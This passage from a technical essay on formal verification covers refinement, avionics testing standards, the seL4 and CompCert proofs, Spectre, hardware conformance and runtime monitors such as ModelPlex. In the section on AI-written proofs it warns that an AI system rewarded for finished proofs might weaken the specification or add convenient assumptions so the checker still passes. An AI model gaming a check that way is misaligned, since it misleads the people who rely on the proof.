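B ⊆ M ⊆ S ⊆ D

Conformance, B ⊆ D, follows from these three links. Proof can establish every link except the one between M and the physical system B.

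Two stages often describe the same thing in different terms. D refers to a temperature, for example, while the code refers to a whole number such as 245. Anyone who claims refinement has to state how the two correspond (here, the number is the temperature in tenths of a degree), and a mistake in that statement can make the proof worthless.

Refinement preserves every requirement that an engineer can check one history at a time, such as the bedroom's 28 °C limit. Engineers can therefore prove R for a short, abstract D and rely on the result for thousands of lines of code.

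Refinement does not preserve requirements about what must remain possible. For example, if D only limited when the heater may be on, a heater that never came on would refine D.

Confidentiality is a less obvious exception. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a specification that lets a program set a public variable to either 0 or 1. A programmer implements this by setting the variable to 0 if a secret value is non-zero, and to 1 otherwise. The specification allows every run, so the program is a valid refinement, but anyone who reads the public variable learns whether the secret is zero. Finding the leak requires comparing two runs that differ only in the secret, because no single run shows it.

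Refinement also guarantees nothing about quantities the abstract model leaves out. If D does not mention time, code can be proved to refine D and still take an hour to run.

### Review, tests and coverage

Most safety-critical software enters service without a proof that its code is correct. For civil aircraft, developers follow DO-178C, a standard that divides the work into high-level requirements, architecture, low-level requirements, source code and object code. They must show that each correctly follows from the one before. *DesCert* (Shankar, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022) counts about 71 objectives in the standard, all or some of which apply, depending on whether a failure could be catastrophic (level A) or only minor (level D).

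Much of the evidence comes from review. Reviewers compare the code with the low-level requirements and trace each requirement to the code that implements it. They also trace the code back to the requirements, because code that implements no requirement may do something nobody analysed.

Testers then derive tests from the requirements. For the heater, they would set the register to 24.4, 24.5 and 24.6 °C and check that the output goes off within 5 seconds at 24.5 and 24.6. The test at exactly 24.5 fails if the programmer wrote "more than 24.5" instead of "24.5 or more". A tester who worked from the code might copy the mistake and expect the heater to stay on at 24.5.

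Structural coverage measures how much of the code these tests exercised. At level C, the tests must execute every statement. At level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

A simplified version of the spoiler logic from the Warsaw accident has three conditions. The spoilers extend if the pilot has armed them and either the landing gear is carrying weight or the wheels are turning fast. Four of the eight possible combinations are enough for MC/DC:

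| Armed | Weight on gear | Wheels turning fast | Spoilers extend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | No |
| Yes | No | No | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The first two rows differ only in whether the pilot has armed the spoilers, so they show that arming matters. The first and third rows show the same for the weight, and the last two show it for the wheels. A decision with 20 conditions has more than a million combinations, but as few as 21 tests can satisfy MC/DC.

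Coverage can reveal code that no test reached, which may point to a missing test or requirement, but it cannot reveal code that somebody forgot to write. It also does not show whether the requirement is right. Software with the Warsaw logic would pass all four tests and still hold the spoilers back on a wet runway.

DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, lets developers replace some reviews and tests with formal proof. They must justify the method and its assumptions. They must also still run tests on the target computer, because a proof about source code does not cover the hardware.

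Engineers can also compare a real system's recorded behaviour with its design model. *Offline Runtime Verification of Safety Requirements using CSP* (Luckcuck, 2021) does this for MASCOT, a pair of robot arms that repair the inside of a British fusion reactor. They copy the movements of a second pair held by an operator. An upgrade let the robot arms make some movements by themselves. The second pair would mirror those movements and could hit the operator, so the designers set a lower speed limit for autonomous mode and added an automatic stop.

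Luckcuck turned the written safety design into a formal model with 321 states. A program then checked whether the model allowed each recorded sequence of events. Writing the model was useful in itself, because it exposed gaps in the design. The document did not make clear, for instance, whether the system could be in two of its modes at once. A recording that passes shows that the arms conformed on that occasion, and only in the respects that the model includes. (Luckcuck's model has one speed where the real arms have several joints to monitor.)

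### The proof of seL4

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps other programs apart. Nothing protects a computer from errors in its kernel, so a single bug can do any amount of damage. In 2009, seL4 had 8,700 lines of C, and its developers had proved 7,500 of them correct, according to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it. The proof ran to 200,000 lines.

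D here is an abstract specification, which defines the effect of each request to the kernel but not how the kernel achieves it. The next level down is an executable specification, which includes the data structures and algorithms. The C code and the compiled binary are the two levels below that. Klein and colleagues proved refinement between each pair of neighbouring levels, mostly by writing proofs by hand and using a program called Isabelle/HOL to check every step. They also proved security properties of the abstract specification, and because the code refines that specification, the properties hold for the code too.

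| What the proof covers | Effort in person-years |
|---|---|
| Executable specification refines abstract specification | 8 |
| C code refines executable specification | 3 |
| Binary refines C code | 2 |
| Programs can't gain authority or alter data without permission | 0.6 |
| Programs can't read data without permission | 3.4 |

The team spent another 9 person-years on general tools and methods, about half a person-year writing the two specifications, and 2.2 person-years designing and programming the kernel. Klein and colleagues estimate that verifying a second kernel in the same way would take 6 person-years, because the tools now exist.

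Proving confidentiality took more than five times as long as proving the other security properties, because of the problem with refinement described above. The abstract specification left several choices open, any of which could hide a leak. The team had to write a second version that settled every choice a program could observe, and then repair the existing proofs to match. They also changed the kernel's scheduler, because its choice of which program to run next could have passed information between programs.

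Student projects and a port to another processor had revealed 16 defects in the code before the team began the C proof in earnest. The C proof revealed another 144. Most were typing errors, misreadings of the specification or places that somebody forgot to update, but many could have crashed the kernel or let an attacker in. In one, the code checked for "no interrupt" by comparing a value with zero, although the hardware signals it with 255. The earlier proof, between the two specifications, led to about 500 changes, roughly half of them to correct errors.

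Changes to the kernel can take a lot of work to verify. After completing the first refinement proof, the team added a new kind of permission. This affected less than 5% of the code, but reverification took about a person-year because the change broke facts that proofs throughout the kernel relied on.

According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the proof still assumes that about 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct, as are the routines that manage the processor's caches and address translation. It also assumes that the handwritten assembly code and the hardware are correct. The seL4 developers review the unproved software by hand, so these parts depend on the same evidence as ordinary software.

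Users also have to check which version they are running. According to a reply in the forum thread *Which code is verified?*, the proof covers a single C file, which the build tools generate for one chosen processor and set of options. Someone who builds seL4 with other options may get a kernel with fewer proofs or none. The seL4 developers add that the proved properties may not cover everything users expect of the kernel.

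### Trusting the compiler

A compiler can turn a correct program into incorrect machine code, and reading the source won't reveal the error. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes a three-year search for such errors using Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers and compared the outputs. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler had made a mistake. They reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

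One of these compilers was CompCert, whose developers have proved that the code it generates behaves as the source program specifies. Csmith found errors in CompCert, but they were outside the proved translation. Some were in the unverified front end, which reads the source text. Others occurred because the model of the PowerPC processor left out a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction, so the compiler could generate an instruction that the processor does not have.

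By early 2011, CompCert's developers had a version in which Csmith could find no wrong-code errors after about six years of processor time. *A clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019) quotes Yang and colleagues' comment that CompCert also lacked the "middle-end" bugs they had found in all the other compilers. The middle end rearranges a program to make it faster, using especially intricate algorithms. This is strong evidence that proof removed a whole class of errors, but weaker evidence about the compiler as a whole, because random programs may seldom exercise the features that a particular project needs.

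Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, examined the places where CompCert could still produce wrong code, from its models of C and the target processor to the way it calls external algorithms.

When the seL4 team first compiled their verified kernel with CompCert, a verified compiler, the kernel crashed. The scripts that told the linker how to join the compiled pieces relied on behavior of GCC, the team's usual compiler, that the C standard does not guarantee. The team soon fixed this. A harder problem was that seL4 deliberately breaks some rules of standard C, as kernels often do. CompCert's proof covers only programs that obey those rules, so the team could not combine it with their proof about the kernel.

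Klein and colleagues used translation validation, which checks the output of one compilation instead of proving the compiler correct for all programs. Their tool converts both the C code and the binary into a common form, and automatic solvers then try to prove, function by function, that the binary does only what the C code allows. With GCC at a moderate optimisation level, the tool validated every function in the original proof except those the team had already assumed correct. At the kernel's normal, higher level, it validated 214 of 266 functions. The kernel typically runs 15–25% slower at the moderate level.

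Translation validation has to be repeated whenever the code changes, but it reduces how much we have to trust. If GCC has a bug that affects seL4, the check should fail. The remaining risk is that a bug in the checking tool hides the compiler bug.

### Bugs around verified code

Three research teams had used proof to build the distributed systems IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, in which several servers keep copies of the same data and must agree even when some crash. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) reviewed the systems' code and specifications, and tested the systems by duplicating network messages, interrupting disk writes and injecting errors from the operating system.

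Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs. They searched for protocol bugs for more than eight months but found none in the protocols that the teams had proved correct. Mature systems without proofs have many protocol bugs.

Eleven of the 16 bugs were in what Fonseca and colleagues call the shim layer, the code that connects the verified program to the network and the disk. Nine of these made servers crash or hang. For instance, Verdi's code relied on each request arriving in one piece, and crashed when it received half of one. It also erased its old saved data before the new copy was on disk, so a crash in between lost both. Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates by a method that can lose or duplicate messages.

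In one case the verified code itself brought the server down. When a recovering server was more than 500,000 requests behind, a function in Verdi ran out of memory. The function computed the right answer, but the proof did not cover memory use.

As with Qantas Flight 72, the classification depends on where the system's boundary lies. The shim layer is part of the environment for someone responsible only for the verified code, but part of the system for whoever operates the server.

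Three more bugs were in the verification tools. Two of them could make a tool accept incorrect programs, one when the computer had incompatible libraries and the other when the operating system interrupted the tool. The last two bugs were in specifications. IronFleet's specification did not require the servers to carry out each request exactly once, although the code did so. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this behaviour by changing seven lines, and the proof still succeeded. A bank using the altered system might have taken the same payment twice. The developers replied that they had known about the omission and did not consider exactly-once behaviour part of the property they had set out to prove.

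Sixteen bugs in three research prototypes do not give a reliable bug rate for verified software in general. In *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a post to a mailing list on system safety, Jones (2017) also objects to the comparison with unverified systems, arguing that the fair comparison is with software that engineers checked by other techniques for the same money. Fonseca and colleagues did not attempt this comparison, so their study cannot show that proof is the best way to spend a fixed budget. It does suggest spending the testing part of that budget where verified and unverified parts meet, since their test tools concentrate there and detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

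### Speculative execution

In January 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two attacks that let one program read another's secrets on many common processors. The attacks exploited the way processors save time by guessing, and could work even if the program under attack had no bugs.

When a processor reaches a decision such as "if the index is within the list, read that item", it may have to wait hundreds of clock cycles for the length of the list to arrive from memory. It guesses the outcome from past experience and carries on. If the guess was wrong, it discards the results. One version of Spectre uses this as follows:

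1. The attacker makes the program read valid items many times, so the processor learns to expect a valid index.
2. The attacker then supplies an index far outside the list, which points to a secret byte. The processor guesses that the index is valid and reads the byte.
3. Still guessing, the processor uses the byte's value to choose one of 256 places in memory and loads that place into its cache, a small store for recently used data.
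4. The processor discovers the mistake and discards its results, but the loaded place stays in the cache.
5. The attacker measures how long it takes to read each of the 256 places. The fast one gives the value of the secret byte.

At 10,000 bytes per second, an attacker could read a 32-byte encryption key in about three milliseconds.

A proof that uses the processor's published instruction set would not have revealed this, because in that model a discarded guess leaves no trace. The chips behaved as specified in their manuals, which did not specify how long each read takes. The hardware models also left out this timing, which an attacker could observe.

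Klein and colleagues had warned in 2014 that their models of seL4 contained neither time nor caches, so the confidentiality proof gave very little assurance about timing leaks. They wrote that such covert channels needed other techniques. The attacks did not refute the theorem, but a customer who had heard only that seL4 "provably" keeps secrets would have expected more than the theorem covered.

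To extend the proof, engineers need both a model of the processor that includes caches and timing and a kernel that clears every trace of one program when it switches to another. Chip makers publish few of the details such a model requires, and each new processor may behave differently. Keeping secrets also matters for safety if a stolen key lets someone send commands to a car or a pacemaker.

### From the drawing to the unit

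Any proof about software ultimately depends on assumptions about the hardware. For seL4, Trustworthy Systems assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer, that it works to its specification, and that its owner runs it within its operating conditions. Klein and colleagues saw a development board violate their hardware assumptions by frequently sending interrupts that their model ruled out. A programmer who trusted the model would have considered the code that handles such interrupts useless and deleted it.

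No two manufactured parts are identical, so D has to give tolerances. D allows the heater's relay up to 15 seconds to open, so one that takes 12 conforms. If new relays take 9 seconds and slow by 2 seconds a year (illustrative figures), they reach the limit after three years, and someone has to test or replace them by then. A relay that has slowed to 18 seconds no longer conforms, but the extra 3 seconds add only 0.05 °C, so the room would peak at 27.55 °C, still within R. The half-degree margin in the derivation gives the owner time to notice the wear.

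Factories often inspect a sample. If inspectors test 300 heaters chosen at random from 100,000 and find no fault, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 1% on the faulty share. As many as 1,000 faulty heaters could still reach customers, so manufacturers usually test every unit of a part whose failure could kill someone. Configuration control is the practice of recording which version of each part and program went into each unit. It connects these tests with the rest of the evidence. Without it, an engineer might prove version 12 of a program correct while the factory installs version 11.

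Some designs are much easier to inspect than others. In September 2006, a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan 90 seconds after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Leaking fuel had reached an exposed part of a duct carrying air at 470 °C, where the insulation was frayed or inadequate. Shankar and colleagues argue that the refuelling system's approved safety case drew attention away from the simple requirement to keep fuel and ignition sources apart. If the duct had been far from the fuel, safety would not have depended on decades-old insulation, and a mechanic could have seen any departure from the design.

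Checking the physical unit is harder. Andrew Dickson, a critic of plans to prove AI systems safe, imagines a machine that makes DNA and comes with a proof that it cannot make a dangerous virus. The owner would still need to know that the machine in the room matches the one described in the proof, with no hidden circuit or manufacturing defect. Checking every transistor would mean taking the machine apart, and a customer who uses it over the internet cannot see it at all. Dickson concludes that such proofs would need intensive and continuing physical inspection.

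Engineers can partly check that a built system matches its design model. For software, they compute a fingerprint of the installed file and compare it with the fingerprint of the verified version. The fingerprint is a short number that almost certainly changes if anyone alters a single bit of the file. Some processors only start software that has the maker's digital signature. Others contain a secret key and can sign a statement of which software they are running, so a customer can check it remotely. For hardware, inspectors can take apart a random sample of chips and compare them with the design. Seals show whether anyone has opened a case, and some devices erase their keys when someone opens them.

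Each check still relies on an assumption. The signed statement is only as trustworthy as the chip that holds the key, and a seal can't be used to detect changes made before it was applied. Sampling works well against accidental defects, which are spread across a production run, but it can miss a single machine that an attacker has altered. Dickson is therefore right that the proof alone can't identify the machine. Airlines have the same problem with aircraft engines, and they deal with it through serial numbers, approved suppliers and regular inspection. These measures leave a small probability of a wrong part, which belongs in the estimate of non-conformance. If the machine's owner has a reason to cheat, that estimate is much harder to make, and someone else has to do the inspecting.

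### Proofs written by AI

The original seL4 correctness proof took 20.5 person-years, 11 of which went into the two refinement proofs. Most of the work on the larger one was finding and proving invariants, facts that hold before and after every operation. AI systems seem well suited to this, because they can propose many candidates and a proof checker will reject the ones that fail. Nobody has to trust the AI system for this, since a small core program in Isabelle/HOL checks each proof step, whoever or whatever wrote it.

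It is uncertain how much AI has already reduced the effort of verification. AI systems can now write many machine-checked proofs, but the seL4 figures come from years of work on a complete kernel, and there seems to be no comparable account of a kernel verified mainly by AI. The reduction would also depend on the project. Even if the two refinement proofs had taken no effort, the first verification of seL4 would still have taken 9.5 person-years for tools and specifications, unless AI had helped with those as well. AI may save the most effort later, when a small change to the code forces people to repair proofs elsewhere.

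Proofs that take less effort still do not show that the specification is right. The two specifications of seL4 took only about half a person-year to write, yet everything else depends on them. IronFleet's proof would have held for servers that repeated a payment, whether a person or an AI system had written the proof. In Chapar, one of the example programs contained a check that could never fail, because it tested a condition the program had already established. Proving that such a check passes is easy but gives the user no information.

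An AI system rewarded for finished proofs may make this worse, because it could weaken the specification or add a convenient assumption and the checker would still accept the result. People therefore still have to read the theorem statement and its assumptions, though they can leave the proof to the checker. They also have to prevent the AI system from changing the statement or the assumptions, and use a checker that fails safely, unlike the two faulty tools that Fonseca and colleagues found.

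One easy test is to break the code on purpose and run the proof again. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that does this automatically by disabling statements and conditions. If the proof still succeeds, the specification probably doesn't require whatever the disabled code did. The test is similar to replacing a car's controller with one that never brakes. It works equally well whether a person or a machine wrote the proof, but it can't find a requirement that both the specification and the code leave out.

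A gap between design and code also remains when engineers prove only the design and leave the code to programmers. Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* argues that although Raft, the protocol that Verdi implements, has a formal specification, code written by people or language models is only as sound as its writers' assumptions. Antithesis sells software testing, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the bugs in Verdi's shim layer support it. AI-written proofs could narrow the gap by making it practical to verify the connecting code too. The proofs would then rest on models of the disk, network and processor, which someone would have to compare with the real ones.

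## Watching the assumptions during operation

Seals and fingerprints can show that a car left the factory with the right parts and software, but not what traffic it will meet. A runtime monitor is a component that checks during operation whether an assumption or a safety condition still holds. Suppose E for an automated car includes the bound "the car ahead never brakes harder than 8 m/s²". Before the car enters service, this bound is a prediction about all the traffic it will ever follow. On the road, a program can use the radar to calculate how hard the car ahead is braking and compare the result with 8 m/s². The monitor cannot make the assumption true, but it can detect that the proof has stopped applying, which helps if the car still has time to respond.

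### Choosing what to check

Monitoring R itself is no use, because the monitor would report a collision only after it happened. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) explains this problem with a water tank that must not overflow. By the time a monitor finds the level above the maximum, the tank has already overflowed. Unlike ordinary software, which can often stop and undo the damage when it breaks a rule, a physical system cannot undo what has happened.

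Monitoring the invariant from the safety proof is not enough either. Once the invariant is false, the proof no longer covers what the controller does. The invariant also describes only what stays true in the model, so monitoring it cannot show whether the real tank behaves like the model.

ModelPlex, the method that Mitsch and Platzer developed, therefore checks something else: whether the model could have produced each change that the sensors observe.

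### ModelPlex step by step

The tank holds at most m litres and now contains x. A controller sets the flow f, which is positive when the tank fills and negative when it drains, and runs again within ε seconds. The model allows any flow from −1 to (m − x)/ε litres per second, so the tank cannot overflow before the controller's next turn. Every run of this model keeps the level between 0 and m. The monitor comes from the model in four steps:

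1. Take one cycle of the proved model, in which the controller chooses a flow and the water then rises or falls.
2. Write the claim "some run of this cycle leads from the previous measurements to the current ones" in differential dynamic logic.
3. Simplify the claim in a theorem prover, which replaces the differential equation with its solution and removes conditions that are always true.
4. Keep what is left. These are the conditions that no proof could settle in advance, and the monitor settles them afresh in each cycle.

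For the tank, only arithmetic remains. If x⁺, f⁺ and t⁺ are the new level, the flow and the time since the last reading, the monitor checks that:

−1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε, x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺, x ≥ 0, x⁺ ≥ 0 and 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε

Suppose the tank holds at most 10 litres and contains 9. The controller runs every 2 seconds and sets the flow to 0.3 litres per second, so the next reading should be 9.6 litres. If it is 9.8, no run of the model matches it, and the proof no longer applies even though the tank has not overflowed.

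Mitsch and Platzer prove that if the tank starts in a safe state and every pair of consecutive readings passes, the level is safe at every reading. Each pair matches a possible step of the model, so the whole sequence matches a possible run, and every run of the model is safe.

ModelPlex produces three kinds of monitor. The one above is a model monitor, which compares the physical result with the model after each cycle. A controller monitor checks each command before it reaches the valves. With 9 litres in the tank, it would reject any flow above 0.5 litres per second and substitute a safe one. A prediction monitor checks whether the tank would stay safe until the next cycle even if the water deviated from the model by a stated amount. This check is needed because a large enough deviation could overflow the tank between readings. If the real system can deviate from the model without limit,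 no monitor can guarantee safety.

In a simulation with readings every 2 seconds, the controller monitor caught an unsafe command at 4 seconds, before it took effect. An unexpected inflow began at 12 seconds, and the model monitor detected it at 14. The controller monitor could not have detected the inflow, because every command during it was correct. The fail-safe action kept the tank from overflowing, but only because the extra inflow was small.

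Real sensors and valves always have some error, so a monitor that checked whether x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺ held exactly would raise alarms constantly. The engineers have to add the expected errors to the model and prove the model safe again. If the level sensor can be wrong by 0.1 litres and the valve can let in 5% too much, the largest safe flow at a reading of 9 litres drops from 0.5 to about 0.43 litres per second.

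Deriving the monitors takes little computing time. KeYmaera X produced controller monitors automatically, taking from 0.3 seconds for the tank to 23.4 seconds for a robot that avoids obstacles.

### The simplex arrangement

A monitor needs something to switch to. Since the 1990s, control engineers have used an arrangement called simplex, which has a high-performance controller, a simple verified controller and a switch between them. The high-performance controller, which may be too complicated to verify, normally runs the system. The switch transfers control to the simple controller when the system nears an unsafe state.

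The switch has to act well before the system becomes unsafe. A state is recoverable if the simple controller can start from it and keep R true from then on. A car travelling at 30 m/s, 10 metres behind a stationary lorry, has not hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the collision. The switch must therefore act while every state that the system could reach before the next check is still recoverable. If it does, nobody has to prove anything about the high-performance controller, so the arrangement also appeals to people who want to guard against failures of a learned component.

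The car that Selvaraj and colleagues analysed, which has a nominal and a safety controller, works in much this way. ModelPlex monitors can also operate the switch. According to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), unlike ordinary simplex monitors, they come with a proof of correctness and check the whole model, including the physics. A switch that checks only the controller's commands would miss a physical fault such as a leaking valve.

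### Adding up the delays

Suppose the 10-litre tank contains 9 litres and the controller is holding the level steady. Just after a reading, the inlet valve starts to leak 0.25 litres per second into the tank. The tank will overflow in 4 seconds. To avoid false alarms, the monitor waits for two bad readings in a row before it opens a drain. (All the figures in this example are illustrative.)

| Stage | Longest time |
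|---|---|
| First reading after the leak starts | 2.0 s |
| Second reading, to confirm | 2.0 s |
| Calculation and command | 0.1 s |
| Drain valve opens | 1.5 s |
| Total | 5.6 s |

The tank overflows 1.6 seconds before the drain is open, although every part of the monitor works as designed.

The engineers could keep the tank at or below 8.6 litres, since the leak adds 1.4 litres in 5.6 seconds. They could act on the first bad reading, which cuts the total time to 3.6 seconds but causes more false alarms. Or they could take a reading every half second, which cuts the total time to 2.6 seconds, but the sensor then has to be accurate enough to detect the 0.125 litres that the leak adds between readings.

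All three remedies assume a leak of 0.25 litres per second. If the valve can stick fully open and let in a litre per second, the tank must never hold more than 4.4 litres. The fallback therefore needs its own bound on how far the real environment can depart from E.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) presents a framework for robots and other AI systems that act physically. Under this framework, engineers should specify five things for each monitored condition: the assumption, the signal and how often it updates, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and who has the authority to confirm or resolve the event. For the tank, the deadline would be 4 seconds, and writing it next to the 2-second update interval would have exposed the problem.

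### Confidence from several monitors

Some assumptions cannot be observed directly enough for a yes-or-no check. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, instead estimate the probability that each one holds. They first verify the system under explicit assumptions, such as "the vehicle started in a region from which it can succeed" and "it moves as the equations predict". They then build a monitor for each assumption and calibrate it so that, for example, the assumption holds about 80% of the time when the monitor outputs 0.8. Finally, they combine the outputs into a single confidence that the proof applies.

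If both assumptions must hold and the monitors give confidences of 0.9 and 0.8, multiplying them gives 0.72. An equally weighted average gives 0.85, which is too high because confidence in both assumptions together can't exceed confidence in the weaker one. Ruchkin and colleagues also tried squaring the product to be more cautious, which gives 0.52. They tried two other methods that learn from recordings of both monitors together.

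Tests of the methods used two simulated vehicles with machine-learned controllers. The first was a car too weak to drive straight up a hill, which had to gain speed on the opposite slope and reach the top within 110 steps. The hill was sometimes steeper than in the verified model. The second was an underwater vehicle that had to stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipeline for the next 30 seconds, with a one-in-three chance that a fin would stick. When the assumptions failed, the car succeeded only 18% of the time and the underwater vehicle only 6%, so the assumptions clearly mattered for safety.

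Each score below is the chance that a method gives more confidence to a randomly chosen safe case than to a randomly chosen unsafe one. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | Car on the hill | Underwater vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| First monitor alone | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Second monitor alone | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Weighted average | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Product | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Logistic regression (learned) | 0.76 | 0.83 |
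| Bayesian estimate (learned) | 0.76 | 0.92 |

Every combination beat both single monitors, but a score of 0.82 still means ranking almost one pair in five the wrong way round. The product was also overconfident. In both studies, its confidence in the worst range of outputs was about 18 percentage points higher than the share of cases that turned out safe. Squaring the product removed the overconfidence for the underwater vehicle but hardly changed it for the car. The theoretical error bounds cover only two monitors and require a form of independence between the assumptions, which is doubtful if, for example, ice can make both assumptions false. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using such confidence as an early warning rather than as the final test of safety, and their results don't support a stronger use.

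### What a monitor can miss

A monitor can check only what it can measure or infer. If a curtain covers the heater's sensor, the reading rises slowly, which E allows, so a monitor that uses only this sensor would detect no violation while the rest of the room passed 28 °C. A second sensor across the room would reveal the difference, but someone has to think of fitting one. Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, extend ModelPlex to quantities that no sensor measures directly, such as the actual effect of a command when a wheel slips. The monitor has to infer these from how other quantities change over time. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) lists what designers must settle in such cases: which variables the monitor can observe, how much history it keeps, how it represents uncertainty,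 and when it can soundly detect a violation. This research agenda also proposes that large AI models could draft monitoring rules from written requirements. Someone would still have to check that each drafted rule preserves the requirement's meaning.

Some violations can be detected only when it is too late for a better response. In the following-distance example, the rear car hit a front car that braked at 10 m/s² instead of 8. A monitor could detect the harder braking at once, but the rear car was already due to brake within half a second. The alarm would prevent the collision only if the rear car could then brake at about 4.4 m/s², and D guarantees only 4.

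False alarms can far outnumber real violations when violations are rare. If a monitor checks an assumption ten times a second and is wrong once in a million checks, it raises a false alarm about every 28 hours. At the earlier estimate of the world leaving E once in 2 million hours, there would be 72,000 false alarms for each real violation. If each false alarm made the car brake hard on a motorway, the monitor could cause more crashes than it prevented. Waiting for a second bad reading removes most random errors, but not errors caused by snow that stays on a camera.

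The fallback has assumptions too. The tank's drain must not be blocked, and its valve may need the power supply whose failure caused the leak. A car that stops in its lane relies on the drivers behind it to react. In many projects the fallback is a person. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025), a small survey of practitioners, found that the most common response to a violation was to notify a human operator (30%), followed by handing over control (20%). Such a fallback assumes that people will react quickly enough, and that assumption failed on the 737 MAX.

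The estimate of harm should include the monitor's benefit as well as its failures. In the driving example, the world left E with a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. Suppose the monitor misses 10% of these violations or detects them too late, and the fallback fails in another 5%. The violations then contribute 7.5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour to the estimate, and the total falls about fivefold, from 5.3 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, before adding any harm from false alarms. This is still about 100 times the target of 10⁻⁹.

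### The objection that a real guarantee needs no monitor

The guarantee was conditional from the start on the world staying within E. As Mitsch and Platzer wrote in their 2016 paper, if the real system does not fit the model, "all bets are off". Some critics of formal safety guarantees argue that anyone who really had a guarantee would not need a monitor, but that argument overlooks this condition.

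The reply is correct, but anyone who relies on the monitor has to include it in the safety argument, with evidence for its detection rate, its delays and its fallback. The objection applies to a developer who advertises the proof as a guarantee of safety and mentions the monitor only as an extra precaution. The proof is still useful, because without it the engineers would not know that the tank's flow has to stay below (m − x)/ε, or how early the drain has to open.

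### Changing the model and reopening the case

After a violation, someone has to find out which premise failed. A reading of 9 m/s² may come from a broken sensor or from a car that braked that hard. Mitsch and Platzer treat frequent violations as a sign that the model needs revising.

Suppose the fleet's records confirm the braking at 9 m/s². The engineers then raise the bound in E and repeat the derivation. At 30 m/s, the required gap grows from 83.2 to 89.4 metres, so they also have to change the software and verify it again. Setting the bound at exactly 9 would repeat the mistake of using the largest value seen so far, so they need a physical reason for the new bound or a margin above 9. If the cars recorded the braking they measured and not just "pass" or "fail", the engineers can compare old journeys with the new bound, though only new journeys can test it.

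The assurance case also has to change when an assumption is violated. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) links each monitor to the part of the case that relies on its assumption. After a violation, that part is labelled "Reopened", with the monitor's log or a record of the response attached. Engineers can then recheck the claims that depend on it without reviewing the whole case by hand. The framework also has confidence monitors intended for risks unknown at design time, but these too can respond only to what they measure.

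Engineers can detect problems before an assumption is violated. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists signs of a shrinking safety margin, including people intervening or a safety filter activating more often. If a car's safety controller takes over twice a week instead of twice a year, the car's surroundings have probably changed, even if it has never broken a bound.

Incidents matter most for assumptions that no monitor covers, because they can reveal a variable missing from E. They also require a decision about the systems already in service, which all share the error. The Lion Air crash was evidence that pilots might not respond as Boeing's hazard assessment assumed, but the 737 MAX was still carrying passengers when the Ethiopian Airlines aircraft crashed the following March. An assurance case therefore needs a rule, agreed before the first incident, for when to restrict or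 ground the fleet while engineers correct the model.

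## Systems with learned components

After the 737 MAX accidents, engineers could identify the false assumption and rewrite the software that relied on it. If an automated car fails to detect a pedestrian, its engineers may have no equivalent code to correct, because a neural network usually interprets the car's camera images. The network is a long chain of simple arithmetic containing numbers called weights, often millions of them. A training program, rather than a programmer, sets the weights by adjusting them repeatedly until the network gives mostly right answers for a large collection of labelled examples.

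### What learning does to the two models

A trained network has a design model of a sort. Its weights determine the output for each input, and a computer that calculates a different output is faulty. But the weights contain no explanation of why an output should be right. Under DO-178C, reviewers trace each requirement to the code that implements it, but nobody can trace "stop for pedestrians" to a group of weights. Researchers have linked some learned concepts to clusters of artificial neurons, but Bloomfield and Rushby consider this well short of the understanding that assurance needs.

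Engineers could instead write D as a requirement on the network's answers, such as "detect every pedestrian". To prove that a network meets it, they would need to define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. The definition would have to include a child in a dinosaur costume and a man half hidden by a van, but exclude a woman pictured in an advertisement on a bus. Nobody has a complete definition, which is largely why developers use machine learning for the task. They train the network on examples and hope that, if it classifies those correctly, it will also classify similar cases correctly.

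Perception also affects the environment side of the argument. Bloomfield and Rushby divide a self-driving car's world model into a local model, which records what is around the car now, and a domain model, which describes how such things move. The formula for a safe following distance belongs to the domain model, and engineers can prove properties of it. But the car applies the formula to the local model, which perception builds. If the local model omits the lorry ahead, the car may accelerate into the lorry even though it applies the formula correctly.

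E therefore needs a statement about perception, such as "every road user within 100 metres appears in the local model, within half a metre of its true position". In Parnas and Madey's terms, this is part of the IN relation between the world and the computer's inputs. The maker of the heater's thermometer can support IN with physics and calibration. For a camera and a network, most of the evidence is the network's accuracy on test images.

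A fatal accident in Arizona shows how perception can fail even when the sensors work. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit a woman who was walking a bicycle across the road. Bloomfield and Rushby list what the car made of her:

| Seconds before impact | Classification |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle |
| 5.2 | Other |
| 4.2 | Vehicle |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other |
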